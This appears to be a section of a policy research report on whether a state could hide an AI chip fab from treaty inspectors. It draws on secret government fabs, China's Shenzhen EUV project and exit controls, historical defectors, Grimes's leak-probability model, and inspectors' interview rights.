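Several US fabs make chips for secret purposes and are the closest public precedents for a fab with hidden output. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and makes codes, built one at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995), the NSA wanted its own plant because commercial firms were unwilling to follow the agency's security rules and delivery schedules. Construction lasted from 1986 to 1990 and cost about $125 million, including equipment. The plant had a 20,000-square-foot (about 1,900-square-metre) cleanroom and was not fully used.

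When the Pentagon released this audit in 2024, it blacked out the plant's capacity and workload. But the NSA's marketing director had described both at a trade conference in the late 1990s, according to Rhea's *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*. The plant typically started 1,000 wafers a month and had about 150 designs in production at once. Its smallest features measured 500 nanometres, and about 15 per cent of its large dies worked. The director named several government customers and identified the others only as "the intelligence community".

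The wafers were 6 inches across and had a quarter of the area of modern ones, so the plant processed as much wafer area as a fab that starts about 250 modern wafers a month. Rhea gives no headcount. The older process would have needed fewer engineers than the minimum crew described above, but the plant also made its own masks and packaged its own chips.

Working on 150 designs at once would have helped keep each one secret, since a technician had little reason to learn about any of them. A secret AI fab would probably make one or two products for years, giving its workers much longer to recognise them.

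The NSA eventually gave up trying to keep the plant modern. The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) put the cost of an initial upgrade at $1.7 billion, which it called "beyond NSA's means". The agency used the plant until 2006 and then mothballed it, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013). The NSA's experience is weak evidence that a government could not afford a secret AI fab, because the NSA needed small batches of many different chips, while the 1,000-wafer AI fab described earlier might produce $4.5 billion worth of processors a year.

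### Secret chips from commercial plants

Other government fabs have been small or specialised. The DoD Inspector General reported that Sandia, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, could make limited quantities of chips that withstand radiation and had supported programmes including the Trident missile. In the same audit, the Inspector General reported that a Navy laboratory in San Diego had a capacity of about 1,500 wafers a year.

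For more advanced chips, the government turned to industry. In 2004 the Pentagon and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry Programme with a contract for IBM to make their custom chips. The programme controlled who could work on the chips, using either export rules or the procedures for secret information. According to NDIA, its most advanced process in 2017 was 32 nanometres, when commercial fabs were already at 14.

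The government had little control over IBM's business decisions. IBM sold its fabs to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nanometres. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) explains that the Pentagon's contracts could then no longer guarantee it state-of-the-art chips. The National Academies found that companies in the programme often struggle to meet the Pentagon's requirements or make a return on its orders (cited in Fortune, 2024).

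The current programme for leading-edge chips is Secure Enclave. Intel (2024) announced that it had been awarded up to $3 billion for the programme, which reportedly involves several of its fabs in more than one state, including Arizona (Tom's Hardware). Intel (2026) says defence customers have tested prototypes made with 18A, an advanced process that it also uses for commercial chips. Because government and commercial wafers go through the same plants, the plants' headcounts do not show how many people handle the secret work.

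All these cases fit the view that a government can classify a fab's products while the fab itself is public. They also suggest that such fabs are small or part of a commercial plant. But the list would not include a fab whose existence was still secret, so these cases do not rule out larger ones.

The American programmes also relied mainly on vetting workers rather than on keeping them ignorant. Those workers could accept secrecy because their work was legal and served their own country's defence.

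A state that wanted to cheat could copy the American arrangement by making illegal AI chips in a declared commercial fab and labelling them as military. Engineers there would be used to customers with code names and would have little reason to ask questions. Inspectors would need a way to check those wafers without learning genuine military secrets. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral outside auditors and methods of sharing data that preserve confidentiality. The paper is mainly about tampering, but the same auditors could count every wafer that left the fab, including the military ones.

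## How does China control engineers in sensitive chip programmes?

China isolates engineers on its most sensitive chip projects from outsiders and often from each other. In 2026 it also tightened its control over who may go abroad. The best-documented of these projects still became public less than a year after its team finished a prototype.

### The machine in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers built an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine by reverse engineering. They completed the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but by December it had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

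ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand. Reuters' sources said the work would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Recruiters favoured Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired, since they knew the technology and faced fewer professional constraints. Two current ASML employees said Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees.

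The veterans were recruited as part of a national drive that began in 2019. Policy documents found by Reuters offered chip experts working abroad help buying a home and signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). Fifty bonuses of 5 million yuan would cost $35 million, about a seventh of the price of one ASML EUV machine.

According to two people familiar with the recruitment, China also gave passports to some recruits who had become citizens of other countries, although it officially prohibits dual citizenship. Border officers could then treat these recruits as Chinese, so the passports might also make it easier to keep them in the country.

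### False names and filmed desks

One ASML veteran received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and he had to call them by those names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the team was building, or even that its members were there.

A separate team of about 100 recent graduates disassembles and reassembles lithography parts. Anyone who reassembles a part successfully receives a bonus. A camera films each desk to document the work. The recordings could help the next person repeat the job, and the cameras probably also discourage theft.

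The government runs the EUV project, but Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Reuters describes several rules for Huawei's chip teams across the country, some of which may not apply in the Shenzhen laboratory. The last two columns of the table are inferences.

| Control | Who it covers | What it makes harder | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
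| False names | Recruits in Shenzhen | Junior staff identifying the experts | Experts recognising each other |
| Desk cameras | The graduates who dismantle parts | Taking or copying a part unseen | Someone leaking the recordings |
| Isolated teams | Huawei's chip teams | One worker describing the whole programme | Coordinators describing it |
| Sleeping on site during the working week | Many of Huawei's chip staff | Meeting outsiders on weekdays | Meeting them at weekends |
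| Restricted phones | Huawei's more sensitive teams | Photographs and location records | Describing the work from memory |

The false names offer little protection in a field where many experts have already met. If the laboratory had 20 ASML veterans and each had worked with a quarter of the others, one informant could name about five colleagues. Four informants could together identify about 15 of the 20, including themselves, if the groups they knew overlapped only by chance.

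### What got out

Reuters relied on at least four people, two of whom had direct or indirect knowledge of the project. They told Reuters what the laboratory was building, how far the work had progressed, when the government wanted results and where some parts came from. The article names the city but not the address, so inspectors would still have had to find the building.

Reuters published the story in December 2025, about nine to eleven months after the prototype was complete and at least two years before the government's target date for working chips. If a secret fab became public at the same stage, other states would have time to respond before it produced much. But the project had been secret since long before the prototype was complete. Reuters does not give a starting date, but if the work began with the recruitment drive in 2019, it stayed out of the press for about six years.

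ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. Some former ASML employees probably had a prototype running by then. Fouquet may not have known about it, or he may have meant a machine good enough for commercial production, which took ASML nearly two decades.

A few traces of the wider effort were public. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, now leads a team at a Shanghai optics institute that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 an institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. Reuters' sources credit the Changchun institute with getting the light to work with the prototype's optics. An analyst could have learned from these public records that China was working hard on EUV, but not that there was a machine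 in Shenzhen.

Nobody has said publicly when foreign intelligence services learned of the laboratory. One China watcher called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). Dutch intelligence had warned in April of that year that China was recruiting employees of Western high-tech companies, so it knew about the method. It may also have known about the laboratory and kept quiet to protect a source. The number of similar projects that have never leaked is also unknown.

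China has since been more open about some of its EUV work. A Shanghai start-up publicly showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026, though it was still three to five years from mass production (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). By then China was advertising its progress (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). This suggests that the secrecy in Shenzhen was meant more to protect people and parts suppliers than to hide that China wanted EUV machines. A state breaking a treaty would have to hide its aim as well.

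### A machine is easier to hide than a factory

The Shenzhen project was building a machine, which is a different problem from running a fab. A prototype can stand idle for a week without ruining any wafers, so it doesn't need round-the-clock shifts or regular deliveries of chemicals. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described the machine as a prototype that had made no chips, so there was no output for anyone to count, ship or steal.

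In other ways the project was more exposed than a fab might be. It needed veterans of one foreign company, optics from several institutes and parts from dealers abroad, and people in all those places knew something about it. Fewer people abroad would know about a fab with Chinese staff and machines.

Foreign parts can also help outsiders check a human source's report. According to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the leading Chinese deep-ultraviolet machine uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML. If an insider described such a lens, Zeiss and ASML might be able to identify the machine it came from.

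### Who can be stopped at the border

In July 2026, Premier Li Qiang signed new rules on leaving and entering China, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). They took effect on 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on export control or technology imports and exports and this "may endanger" industrial or technological security.

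The official Chinese text requires only that the conduct might endanger security, although several news reports wrote that it must actually do so. The article also sets no time limit on this kind of ban, while its bans for crimes abroad and passport fraud last six months to three years.

Officials normally have to tell the person in writing why they have imposed an exit ban and how to challenge it. Article 6 lets them withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer on a secret project might learn of a ban only at the airport.

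Article 3 lets immigration officers ask about the purpose of a trip and demand documents and electronic data. Anyone who writes an invitation for a traveller is responsible for its accuracy. A foreign intelligence service that invited an engineer to a sham conference would have to expect someone to check the invitation.

The rules may also apply to Taiwanese engineers, whom Beijing regards as Chinese citizens. Taiwan's government warned that Taiwanese people working in the mainland's chip industry could face exit bans, and a Beijing spokesperson replied that they had no need to worry (Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026)). If Beijing applied the rules to them, it could stop some of the foreign-trained engineers described earlier from going home and talking about their work.

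### What counts as a breach

Lawyers disagree about how broadly Article 4 applies. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control advice, reads it as a clear legal basis for stopping people who might threaten national security, even if they have broken no specific rule. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, say it requires both a breach and a possible danger, and that a person's job or employer is not enough. The wording of Article 4 supports Song and Guan's reading.

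The difference may matter little in practice, because a breach can be minor. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. An engineer who answered a former colleague's question over dinner in Amsterdam might have broken the rules, even if they carried no documents.

The government can also widen the category by changing its list of controlled technologies. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, banning the export of 14 and restricting the rest. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models and computing clusters, and the others concern medicine and solar power. Chipmaking is not one of the three fields. The ministry also promised automatic licences in several cases, such as when a Chinese company has its AI chips made abroad. Even so, the change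 could require AI engineers to get licences for foreign work that was previously unrestricted.

China was stopping people from leaving the country before it had these rules. In March 2026 it reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, from leaving while officials examined the company's sale to Meta. China blocked the sale in April, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

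### Permission to travel, and passports in a safe

Some experts need permission to travel abroad even if they have done nothing wrong. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. In September it reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. Its sources expected the list of names to grow, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site.

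*愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) notes that China already had such limits on travel abroad for nuclear scientists, important university researchers and heads of state-owned companies. The article treats the September rules as the legal basis for extending them. The rules seem a doubtful basis for limits on families, because Article 4 covers only people who have broken a rule themselves.

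Employers can also keep workers from going abroad by holding their passports. In March 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some researchers' passports. Many Chinese public bodies do the same with officials, including managers of state-owned companies. Song and Guan explain that refusing to hand in a passport is generally an internal disciplinary matter, and that border officers stop people only if a government department has issued a formal ban. But a worker whose employer already has their passport can't leave even if there is no ban.

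China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, goes further than the new exit rules by allowing the state security ministry to stop citizens from leaving if they might harm national security abroad, even if they have not broken any rules. The revision also widened the definition of spying to include passing on any documents or data that relate to national security. Soon after it took effect, the ministry opened a public social media account and called on the whole population to help catch spies. Citizens can earn 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) or more for an especially valuable tip. The most serious espionage can carry the death penalty.

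A worker in a secret fab would have to worry about colleagues as well as guards, because a technician could earn a reward worth several months' wages for reporting an agent who asked too many questions.

### Beijing's reasons

Chinese justice, police and immigration officials present the exit rules as a response to crime. They said some people had left the country improperly and then transferred technology illegally, while others had been tricked into working for gambling and fraud gangs. The immigration authority told Global Times that the rules would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business.

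A professor at China's police university, speaking anonymously, argued in the same article that other countries have similar powers. Australia can refuse a passport to someone it reasonably suspects of endangering security, and the United States can refuse one to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to its national security. He has a point, and American limits on working in Chinese fabs also restrict how engineers may use their skills.

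The bigger concern is how officials will use their discretion. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said the terms were vague and outsiders would learn their meaning only from actual cases. If officials withhold notice on security grounds, many of those cases may never become public. Another Singapore academic, Dylan Loh, thought the rules were partly meant to send a message about leaks. Asia Times (2026) similarly describes them as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from passing on their know-how. The rules could discourage engineers from doing so even if officials impose few bans.

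### What the controls cost

Travel limits give foreign intelligence services fewer chances to meet engineers abroad, where meetings are usually safer for both sides. With fewer trips to monitor, Chinese counterintelligence could also watch each one more closely. The limits would make less difference to technicians, who seldom travel abroad for work. Travel limits also don't stop anyone from talking inside China, and Reuters does not say where its sources were when they talked.

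A state that makes it hard for engineers to leave will also find it harder to recruit them. A retired ASML engineer with children in the Netherlands might accept a false name and a large bonus but refuse a job that could keep him from visiting them. If one engineer in five accepted, instead of the one in three assumed earlier, a fab that needed 100 would have to approach 500. The 400 who refused would know about the hiring, twice as many as before.

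Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might now leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. Those who leave would know many of the people who stay, and could help a foreign government identify who had disappeared into secret work. Some of those who stay may resent the limits, which could make them more willing to talk. The rules are less than three months old, so it is too early to see either effect.

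Border officers need a list of names to enforce a travel ban or a permission rule. A list covering the minimum crew of about 340, plus a spouse and one child each, would have about 1,000 names. Anyone who stole it would know whom to watch. The list could also undermine a cover story, because the family of an engineer who supposedly made car chips would have no obvious reason to need permission for a holiday abroad.

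The state could hide the crew in a much longer list, such as all of China's roughly 190,000 chip manufacturing workers. But if each of them asked to travel once a year, officials would have to decide about 760 requests every working day, and far more people would have a reason to be angry. Keeping the crew's passports at the plant would avoid the need for a central list, but every technician would then know that the plant was not an ordinary chip factory.

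## When do insiders talk, and how does the risk grow with headcount?

Insiders tend to talk when their circumstances change, such as when they lose a job, first travel abroad or see their government weaken. Several of the best-known secrets lasted about a decade or longer before an insider talked. The risk rises with the number of people who know, but nobody has measured how quickly. For a fab with 3,000 staff, the chance that someone exposes it within five years could be anywhere from about 1 per cent to over 99 per cent.

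### Two defectors from the Soviet germ-weapons network

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, in 1972. Within about two years it had founded Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed and produced germ weapons. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, and that the defence ministry's own germ-weapons laboratories employed another 15,000.

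The other published totals are similar. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, puts the whole programme at more than 60,000 people, and *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts it at about 70,000. The second figure also comes from Alibek, so it doesn't independently confirm the first. The article adds that only about 9,000 of Biopreparat's staff were scientists and engineers.

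Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He later told his British handlers that he couldn't sleep because he kept thinking about the work, according to the encyclopedia article *Vladimir Pasechnik*. He began planning to defect in 1988, but the state had never let him travel abroad. In 1989 it sent him to France, where he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum.

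Christopher Davis, then in British defence intelligence, helped to question Pasechnik. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis says that British analysts already knew "quite a lot of the bones" of the programme but lacked detail about the weapons. Pasechnik told them that the Soviet Union was preparing plague and smallpox for use against whole populations.

Before Pasechnik arrived, few people outside the intelligence services had wanted to believe the analysts. Anthrax had escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, yet a senior British official still called the threat from biological weapons nebulous. Davis blames a myth that the United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969 because they didn't work. Pasechnik's account persuaded governments partly because it explained clues they already had.

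The British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow the following April, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four of the sites. Their hosts had cleaned up and prepared cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, they told Davis that the light in a steel test chamber didn't work, and one of them grabbed his arm when he took out a torch. They said workmen with hammers had dented the chamber's door, but Davis concluded that the dents came from explosive tests. Without a defector, the team would have known much less about which institutes to visit or what to look for.

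Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, resigned from the army after a visit to the United States and went home to Kazakhstan, where officials also wanted germ weapons. The KGB began to follow him, and he defected in 1992. According to The Independent, his account matched Pasechnik's.

Biopreparat had kept its secret for about 15 years, partly by limiting what each person knew. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says that even its managers knew little about decisions at the top. They did learn some military secrets from army scientists while working or relaxing with them. Davis suspected that some of the staff he met had never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention.

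The KGB also gave the scientists a reason to stay loyal. According to Zilinskas, it told them in compulsory briefings that the United States had a secret programme too, so the Soviet Union had to keep up. Some scientists found this crude, but others may have believed it. A state with a secret fab could tell its engineers the same thing about its rivals. Senior people who travelled would be the least likely to keep believing it, and they also know the most.

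### A technician at Dimona

Israel built an underground plutonium plant at its nuclear research centre near Dimona in the 1960s. American officials visited the centre several times that decade without finding the plant. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, worked there from the late 1970s until he lost his job in 1985, and secretly took dozens of photographs. He had come to oppose Israel's nuclear weapons and gave his story to the *Sunday Times* in London, which published it in October 1986.

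The newspaper reported that about 2,700 people worked at Dimona and only about 150 could enter the underground plant. Foreign governments already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, but Vanunu's evidence suggested that it had 100 to 200, far more than most outsiders had thought. Nuclear scientists examined his photographs and questioned him before the newspaper published anything. Israeli agents had kidnapped him by the time of publication, and he spent 18 years in prison.

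Vanunu's job gave him access to the right building and he brought pictures, though he was neither a manager nor a scientist. A fab technician with a photograph of a wafer could be just as persuasive, and would probably be easier to approach than the plant's director.

### The uranium separators that outsiders missed

In the 1980s Iraq began building calutrons, the machines that the Calutron Girls had operated at Oak Ridge. Western analysts mostly looked for other ways of making bomb material, because the United States had long since abandoned calutrons as inefficient. Iraq's calutrons stayed secret for most of a decade, although thousands of people worked on its nuclear programme.

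After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, an Iraqi engineer reached American forces and described the machines. In June, international inspectors followed a convoy of lorries carrying the machines away and took photographs while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

Likewise, if analysts were looking only for EUV machines, an insider could tell them that a secret fab was using older ones. But the Iraqi engineer spoke only after his country had lost a war and inspectors had gained the right to enter it. In peacetime, he would have found it harder to reach anyone, and Iraq could have refused an inspection.

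### Hussein Kamel's two messages

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995 after a feud within the ruling family. Iraq could not know what he would say, so it hurried to release information first. It led inspectors to a large store of documents on Kamel's farm and admitted that it had filled weapons with germs.

Davis reports that Iraq had secretly made about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 84,250 litres of anthrax, and by its own account had prepared 25 missiles with germ warheads. A state with a secret fab might also respond to a senior defector by declaring the plant before he could describe it. The National Academies note that a government can never be certain how far insiders have compromised a secret programme.

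A defector can more easily prove that a programme exists than that it has ended. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. This was largely true, but few governments believed it. Iraq had lied so often that UN inspectors still had no confidence in 1999 that it had abandoned germ weapons, according to Davis. In 2002 American officials cited Kamel's defection as proof that Iraq hid weapons, without mentioning that he had said they were destroyed.

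### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries. American officials, who knew him by the code name Curveball, read roughly a hundred reports of his interviews. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented his claims to the United Nations in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Investigators later found no such laboratories, and in 2011 Janabi admitted that he had made them up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

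His story was believable because he knew the subject and because it resembled a real programme. Davis had reported in 1999 that Soviet planners wanted mobile plants that inspectors could not find. However, satellite images showed a wall where Janabi described lorries driving through one end of a building, and some analysts explained the wall away. Another Iraqi source seemed to support his claims, but American defence intelligence had already labelled that man a fabricator.

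Honest sources make mistakes too. During the Second World War, German officers questioned Soviet prisoners about their country's germ weapons, and Zilinskas says that some of the answers were wrong but many were useful. An error therefore doesn't prove that a source is lying, but it does give analysts a reason to question the source again in person, which the Americans did not do with Janabi before the Iraq War.

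Any engineer who had worked in a legal fab could easily write a false report about a secret one, describing the machines, shifts and gas alarms correctly but giving a false location. The most valuable details are therefore those that an outsider can check, such as an address, machine serial numbers or the names of colleagues who have disappeared from their old jobs.

Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a secret fab. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that a real insider will report the fab this year if it exists, and a 5 per cent chance that someone will send a convincing false report whether or not it exists. One convincing report would raise the analysts' estimate to about 35 per cent. A second, independent report would raise it to about 72 per cent, but a second source who was repeating the first one's story would leave it at about 35 per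 cent.

### What had changed before they talked

The table compares the five true accounts. The numbers for Dimona and Iraq are approximate.

| Insider | People in the programme | Years hidden | What had recently changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik | At least 50,000 | 15 | First trip abroad |
| Alibek | At least 50,000 | Already exposed | Trip abroad, collapse of the Soviet Union |
| Vanunu | 2,700 | 20 | Lost his job |
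| Iraqi engineer | Thousands | Most of a decade | Iraq lost a war |
| Kamel | Thousands | 7, for the germ factory | Family feud |

Conscience or political conviction mattered to at least two of these men, but both had worked in their programmes for years before they acted. A secret fab with steady jobs, no foreign travel and a stable government would avoid most of these triggers. China's exit rules remove one of them. But no manager can prevent every redundancy, quarrel or political crisis over a fab's lifetime.

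### A formula for leaks

The best-known attempt to put a number on the risk comes from the debate about conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asks how long large groups could have kept secrets such as a faked moon landing. In simple form, his model is:

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−pNt)

If N people know the secret for t years, and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, the expected number of leaks is pNt. If leaks happen at random, the chance that none has happened by then is exp(−pNt).

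Grimes's main estimate of p is about four in a million. At that rate, 3,000 people would produce an average of 0.06 leaks over five years, which gives a 6 per cent chance of exposure. The table also shows the results for the minimum crew of about 340 estimated earlier, and for a case in which only 50 officials and managers know that a fab is undeclared.

| People who know | p = 4 in a million | Ten times higher | A hundred times higher |
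|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 340 | 0.7% | 7% | 49% |
| 3,000 | 6% | 45% | Over 99% |

Grimes's full version replaces pN with the chance of at least one leak in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N. The results are almost the same when the risk is low, but in the bottom right-hand corner of the table his version gives about 97 per cent.

Grimes's *Correction* (2016) revises his equation for groups that change in size. The original implied that the chance of exposure could fall as members died, which is impossible because nobody can undo a leak. The corrected version adds up the risk year by year. The table is unaffected because it assumes groups of constant size.

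The corrected version is useful for a fab because people who leave still know the secret. If a crew of 340 lost and replaced 18 per cent of its members each year, the rate in China's chip industry in 2022, about 650 people would know the secret after five years. The expected number of leaks over those five years would be 45 per cent higher than for a crew that never changed.

### Where "four in a million" comes from

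Grimes estimated p from three American scandals:

- Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting internet users' data through a programme called PRISM.
- Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated.
- Frederic Whitehurst exposed unscientific forensic work at the FBI.

For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time the secret came out, and calculated p from that. He counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, all the officers of the Public Health Service as knowing about Tuskegee, and all the FBI's forensic staff as knowing the secret in the third case. He chose these generous headcounts to keep p low and so give the conspiracy theories their best chance.

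The table adds results from applying the same method to Biopreparat and Dimona.

| Secret | People counted | Years | p, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |
| Biopreparat, all staff | 50,000 | 15 | 0.9 |
| Biopreparat, scientists and engineers | 9,000 | 15 | 5.3 |
| Dimona, all staff | 2,700 | 20 | 13 |
| Dimona, underground plant | 150 | 20 | 235 |

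The highest figure for p is more than 250 times the lowest. A fab with 3,000 people would have about a 1 per cent chance of exposure over five years at the lowest figure, and would be almost certain to be exposed at the highest. Doubling the staff can at most double the risk, so uncertainty about p matters far more than uncertainty about headcount.

Estimates of p vary partly because researchers must decide who knew the secret and when it began. Counting only the people who could enter Dimona's underground plant makes p 18 times higher. Grimes dated the FBI scandal from 1992, but says that starting in 1932, when the laboratory opened, would lower p to about 21 in a million.

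Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if exactly 30,000 people had known about PRISM, one exposure after six years would give a 95 per cent range for p of about 0.14 to 20 in a million. More cases from similar programmes would narrow this range. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reuses the original estimate of p and adds no new cases.

None of these cases is still secret. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes this selection bias a central objection. Grimes accepts that the bias could raise p, but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset it.

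Tuskegee is consistent with the model, although Hagen also argues that it refutes it. Hagen's argument is that the study ran for 40 years, not 25, if the deception began in 1932, so a group of several thousand can keep a secret that long. But with 6,700 people and a p of four in a million, the model gives a secret about a one in three chance of surviving for 40 years.

### Workers are not independent

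The formula treats each worker's decision as independent, but in a real fab the same conditions affect everyone. A public arrest could frighten the whole crew into silence, while an accident or a wage cut could make many people angry at once. At Biopreparat, for example, the fall of the Soviet Union loosened control over everyone.

These shared conditions make headcount a less reliable guide to risk. Suppose a treaty partner doesn't know whether p in a country is 4, 40 or 400 in a million, and thinks all three equally likely. A fab of 3,000 people then has a 50 per cent chance of exposure in five years, which is the average of the three results in the earlier table. Using the average p, 148 in a million, would wrongly give 89 per cent. If the country is very good at keeping people quiet, it will keep nearly all of them quiet, and hiring more adds little risk.

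People can also influence each other directly. A technician who hears a colleague complain may feel safer speaking out, or may report the colleague for a reward. An intelligence service that recruits one engineer can ask for the names of others who are unhappy.

### Who knows enough, and who will listen?

Most workers at a secret site can't expose it in any useful way. Hagen criticises Grimes for assuming that all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have known about a faked moon landing, when a few hundred might have been enough to stage one. Similarly, many workers at a secret fab may not know what it makes or that it is illegal.

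People can also expose a secret without being part of it. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of Grimes's three whistleblowers had helped carry out the wrongdoing he exposed. Hagen replies that all three at least worked for the institutions concerned. For a secret fab beside a declared one, this means the headcount should include engineers at the declared fab who can see what is happening.

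Even good information can fail to convince anyone. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said in 2006 that his employer was giving the National Security Agency access to huge amounts of data. Two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Snowden, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study, and another group sent an editorial about it to two leading newspapers, which did nothing.

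A better formula would include both problems:

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−pqKt)

K is the number of people who know enough to expose the fab, p is the yearly chance that one of those people tries to report it, and q is the chance that a report reaches someone who believes it and can act.

Grimes's figure of four in a million already counts only successful exposures and spreads them over whole institutions, so using it in this formula would wrongly reduce the risk twice for the same reasons. If 1,000 of the National Security Agency's 30,000 staff knew enough about PRISM and one attempt in four succeeded, the p for attempts would be 120 times higher, or about 480 in a million.

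If 600 of a fab's 3,000 workers knew enough and one attempt in four succeeded there too, the chance of exposure within five years would be about 30 per cent. That is five times the original 6 per cent, because a fifth of the fab's staff would know enough, compared with one in thirty at the agency in this example. If a cover story cut the 600 to 50, the chance of exposure would fall to about 3 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that hiding the breach from most of the engineers would protect a fab more than reducing its staff.

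A treaty partner would probably listen more readily than newspapers did in the American cases. It would want such reports, could compare them with satellite images and would need less proof to start asking questions. It might also keep what it learned secret. The public first heard Pasechnik's name in 1994, for example, five years after he had told the British government about Biopreparat.

Foreign intelligence services can also raise p by looking for unhappy workers and offering them money or a way out. People who expect this to work well think detection is more likely than the original model implies. In the 2026 online debate about "AI 2040: Plan A", a proposal for international limits on AI, one participant thought it over 70 per cent likely that espionage would uncover a covert AI project if the leading powers had already dismantled their chip supply chains. The participant gave no calculation,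 and the estimate was for AI projects rather than fabs.

In the simple formula, a project with 1,000 people would have a 70 per cent chance of exposure within five years if p were about 240 in a million, which is close to the result for the FBI. That might be realistic for a project that foreign spies were trying to infiltrate. But it is about 60 times Grimes's main estimate, and no published data on chip workers could show which figure is more accurate.

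## Could a treaty make states declare specialists and allow interviews?

A treaty could require both. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question anyone who works at a plant they visit, and in 2002 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to name its weapons specialists and let inspectors question them alone. But most states would want an official present at interviews, and a state with a secret fab would leave the fab's workers off its list. Inspectors would probably learn more from those workers' former colleagues.

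### What inspectors may already ask

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors may interview any of a facility's staff, but only with representatives of the inspected state present. Those representatives can object to a question as irrelevant. If the chief inspector insists on it, the team submits the question in writing and the state replies instead of the worker. Inspectors can note any refusal in their report. The state also arranges interpreters, so a worker might have to speak through a government employee while the state's representatives listen.

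After an alleged chemical attack, inspectors can question people who have never worked at a facility, including victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff, according to the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*. A fab treaty would need a similarly broad right, because a right to question a plant's current staff would not cover an engineer who left last year.

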